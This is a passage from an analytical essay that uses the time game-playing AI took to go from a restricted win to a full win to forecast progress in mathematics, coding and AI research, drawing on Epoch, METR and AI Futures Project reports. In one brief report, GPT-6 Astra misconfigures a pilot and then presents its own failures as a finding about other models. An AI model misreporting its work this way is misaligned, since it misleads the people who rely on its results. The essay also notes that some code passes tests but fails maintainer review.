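A Go program can play millions of games against itself and find out immediately who won each one. Most work can't be scored this way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. For tasks that need judgement, the lag might be longer than a decade.

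Other differences make the game lags too long. Labs often stopped work on a game once the publicity was over, whereas a company that sells coding tools has a commercial reason to keep improving them. Excluding the 23 idle years in checkers, and the years since OpenAI and DeepMind last played Dota 2 and StarCraft II in public, cuts the total waiting time from 147 years to about 110 and raises the completion rate from 5.4% to 7.3% a year.

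General-purpose models also share skills across tasks, while the programs that beat Lee Sedol and OG could each play only one game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a single-player strategy card game, to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. This is a restricted success because the game has 20 harder settings, but six months is very fast. Skills are shared unevenly, however. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A harness can also make a general model look more capable than it is, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 games.

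François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, raised a more basic objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a system's skill at a task depends on the knowledge its designers build in, how much it practises, and its ability to generalise. With enough built-in knowledge and practice, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so a high score is weak evidence of generalisation. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into skill at new tasks.

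OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of simulated play to become skilled with 17 heroes. That result reveals little about the other 100 heroes and nothing about any task outside Dota 2. The lag measures how long a team took to master the rest of one game, and there is no reason for other tasks to take a similar amount of time.

The best reply is that a forecaster usually wants to know when a machine will do a task, even if it gained the skill through heavy training. The resources needed for that training do matter, but general models have changed them, since one training run now produces skill at thousands of tasks. Results on Chollet's own test also support this reply. Programs did badly for five years on ARC, the set of unfamiliar visual puzzles he published with the paper, until OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% in December 2024. The leading models' very low first scores on ARC-AGI-3, a later test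 in the series, suggest that they had become better at generalising only up to a point.

The reply works for forecasts about a named task, but much less well for forecasts about general ability. Even a long list of wins achieved through heavy game-specific training or engineering is weak evidence about when AI will be able to learn any job that a person can, and so is a list of the delays between those wins.

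### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school students. They have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems worth seven points apiece. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's problems. They scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

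It helped the systems that people translated the problems into a formal language whose proofs a computer can check, and that they could take much longer than the contestants. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others.

Both restrictions lasted just under 12 months. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model had solved five of the six new problems, reading them in ordinary language and writing ordinary proofs within the contest's time limits. Both scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. This was not yet line A (a win over a champion) by the standard used for games, since five students had perfect scores of 42.

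AI then moved beyond contests to problems that no human had solved. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. The proof came about 27 months after the silver-medal result, a shorter gap than the lag in any of the 13 games.

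If the Olympiad were a random draw from the same class as the 13 games, it would have had a one in 14 chance of finishing faster than all of them. One surprise of that size doesn't refute the game anchor, especially as the Olympiad case is famous partly because it went so fast. But adding it to the other cases would raise the completion rate for the first five years only from 1.6% to 3.2% a year, so a forecaster who sticks with the games would keep being surprised if mathematics turned out to be typical.

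Mathematics is like games in that a computer can check a formal proof as reliably as it can score a game of Go, and AlphaProof had practised on a huge number of formal statements. As in Go and poker, the wait ended with a new method. The 2025 systems used a general model that reasons in ordinary language, rather than AlphaProof with more time. The large difference from games was that several rich companies were already building such models for other reasons, so the new method came only a year later.

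### Code that passes tests but fails review

The wait has lasted longer in software development. In a common benchmark, an AI agent receives a real bug report and succeeds if the repaired program passes a set of automated tests. In a project that people use, a maintainer also has to accept the change, and maintainers care whether the code is readable, documented and unlikely to break anything else.

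In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent passed the tests on 38% of its attempts, but none of the passing changes that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. In a larger study published in March 2026, maintainers said they would not merge about half of the changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests.

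The agents in the second study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably better. They also had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would. So the study doesn't show that agents were unable to write acceptable code. But passing the tests was a restricted win, and a forecaster who treated the benchmark score as a measure of finished work would have overestimated the amount of finished work by a factor of two.

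Human review can also cause a lag. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up. Such a lag can continue after the agents' own work is good enough, until somebody trusts a machine to review it.

OpenAI's internal figures show a similar unevenness. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

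### Turning the gap into months

METR's best-known measure can express this gap as a delay. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026 on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

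OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on research tasks of two to four hours. Reaching 27 hours takes 2.8 to 3.8 doublings. If horizons on real work double as fast as those on METR's tasks, real work is 10 to 14 months behind.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gets a larger gap by requiring 80% success. He estimates that METR-style horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. That is just over five doublings, or a delay of about a year and a half. Naam disputes the assumption behind this conversion, arguing that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If so, the gap is widening and the delay has no fixed length.

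Naam's ratios depend on horizons that he extrapolated from general benchmark scores. He discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees give to agents may be impossible, which would hold down success rates on real work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible error in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, that error alone would shift the delay by about four months.

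Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The delay in months is therefore a rough guide when the gap is small and a poor one when it is large.

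METR has begun to test work that software can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. But METR rated newer models as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. That is quick progress, though one rating scale is not enough to establish a trend.

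Epoch AI measured the gap with its own work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Staff graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards they apply to colleagues. The two leading models met 65% of those standards. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, set a length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

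Three weeks later Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The two that topped Epoch's general index of benchmark scores were almost level on it, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The index therefore did not predict which of the two would do better on the work tasks.

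The remaining wait could be longer or shorter than a score of 82% implies. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be earning the easier points first, and a report with one serious error still goes back to its author. But a task can also stop needing a human all at once, when the last errors disappear. Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

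### How timeline forecasters handle the gap

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a method very close to the inference from games in *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. In this method, called benchmarks and gaps, the forecasters first estimated when AI would reach the ceiling of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They then listed what would still separate such a system from a superhuman programmer, including longer projects, larger codebases, work without ready-made feedback, and cost and speed. They estimated how many months each gap would take to close and allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

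This handles a restricted win better than a single lag, because it lists the restrictions that remain. Its weakness is that the length of each gap is a judgement. A record of how long similar gaps took to close would help. The game lags are one of the few such records, but they measure whole games, not separate gaps.

The group later built a model around METR's time horizons, then grew dissatisfied with it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Specifically, they extrapolate the uplift minus one. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the uplift minus one is 0.5, and doubling it three times raises the uplift to 2, then 3, then 5.

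In November they moved much further, because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

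They then forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. The table lists their methods.

| What the method extends or assumes | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| recent growth in AI's research judgement, in a straight line | July–September 2027 |
| staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
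| share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| extra coding speed-up for each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| a simple model of AI improving its own software | 2027 |
| the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their methods agree closely but are far from independent, because most start from estimates of how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. An error in those estimates would move several dates together, and METR's range is wide enough for that to matter. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale, it could be speeding up work by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. Outsiders can't narrow this range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR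 found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the same report as showing that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The main question is whether it will compound. The game record has no equivalent of such compounding, because a stronger Go program never helped build the next one the way a coding agent helps build its successor.

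The group's forecasts have moved substantially in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A forecast based only on the lags in old games would not change with news like this, so it would avoid overreaction but also leave out new evidence.

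In the worked forecast, the game lags imply a roughly 2% to 10% chance of an automated researcher by March 2028, while the AI Futures Project now thinks a more demanding version will probably exist by then. Moving from 8% to 50% would take evidence about 12 times as likely if the researcher will arrive by that date as if it won't. Starting from 2.4%, the evidence would have to be about 40 times as likely.

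A measured doubling of research speed might be that strong if outsiders could check it. Given the redactions, METR's wide range and Epoch's results on ordinary office tasks, the public evidence alone doesn't seem to support a factor as high as 12. But the Olympiad result is a good reason not to start from 8%, because it shows that general models can lose their restrictions in a year when the work is easy to check. Some AI research is easy to check, such as making a training run faster, but deciding which experiment is worth running is not. The game lags are a better guide to research that is hard to check, though even there they give only a rough idea of how long a gap can last.
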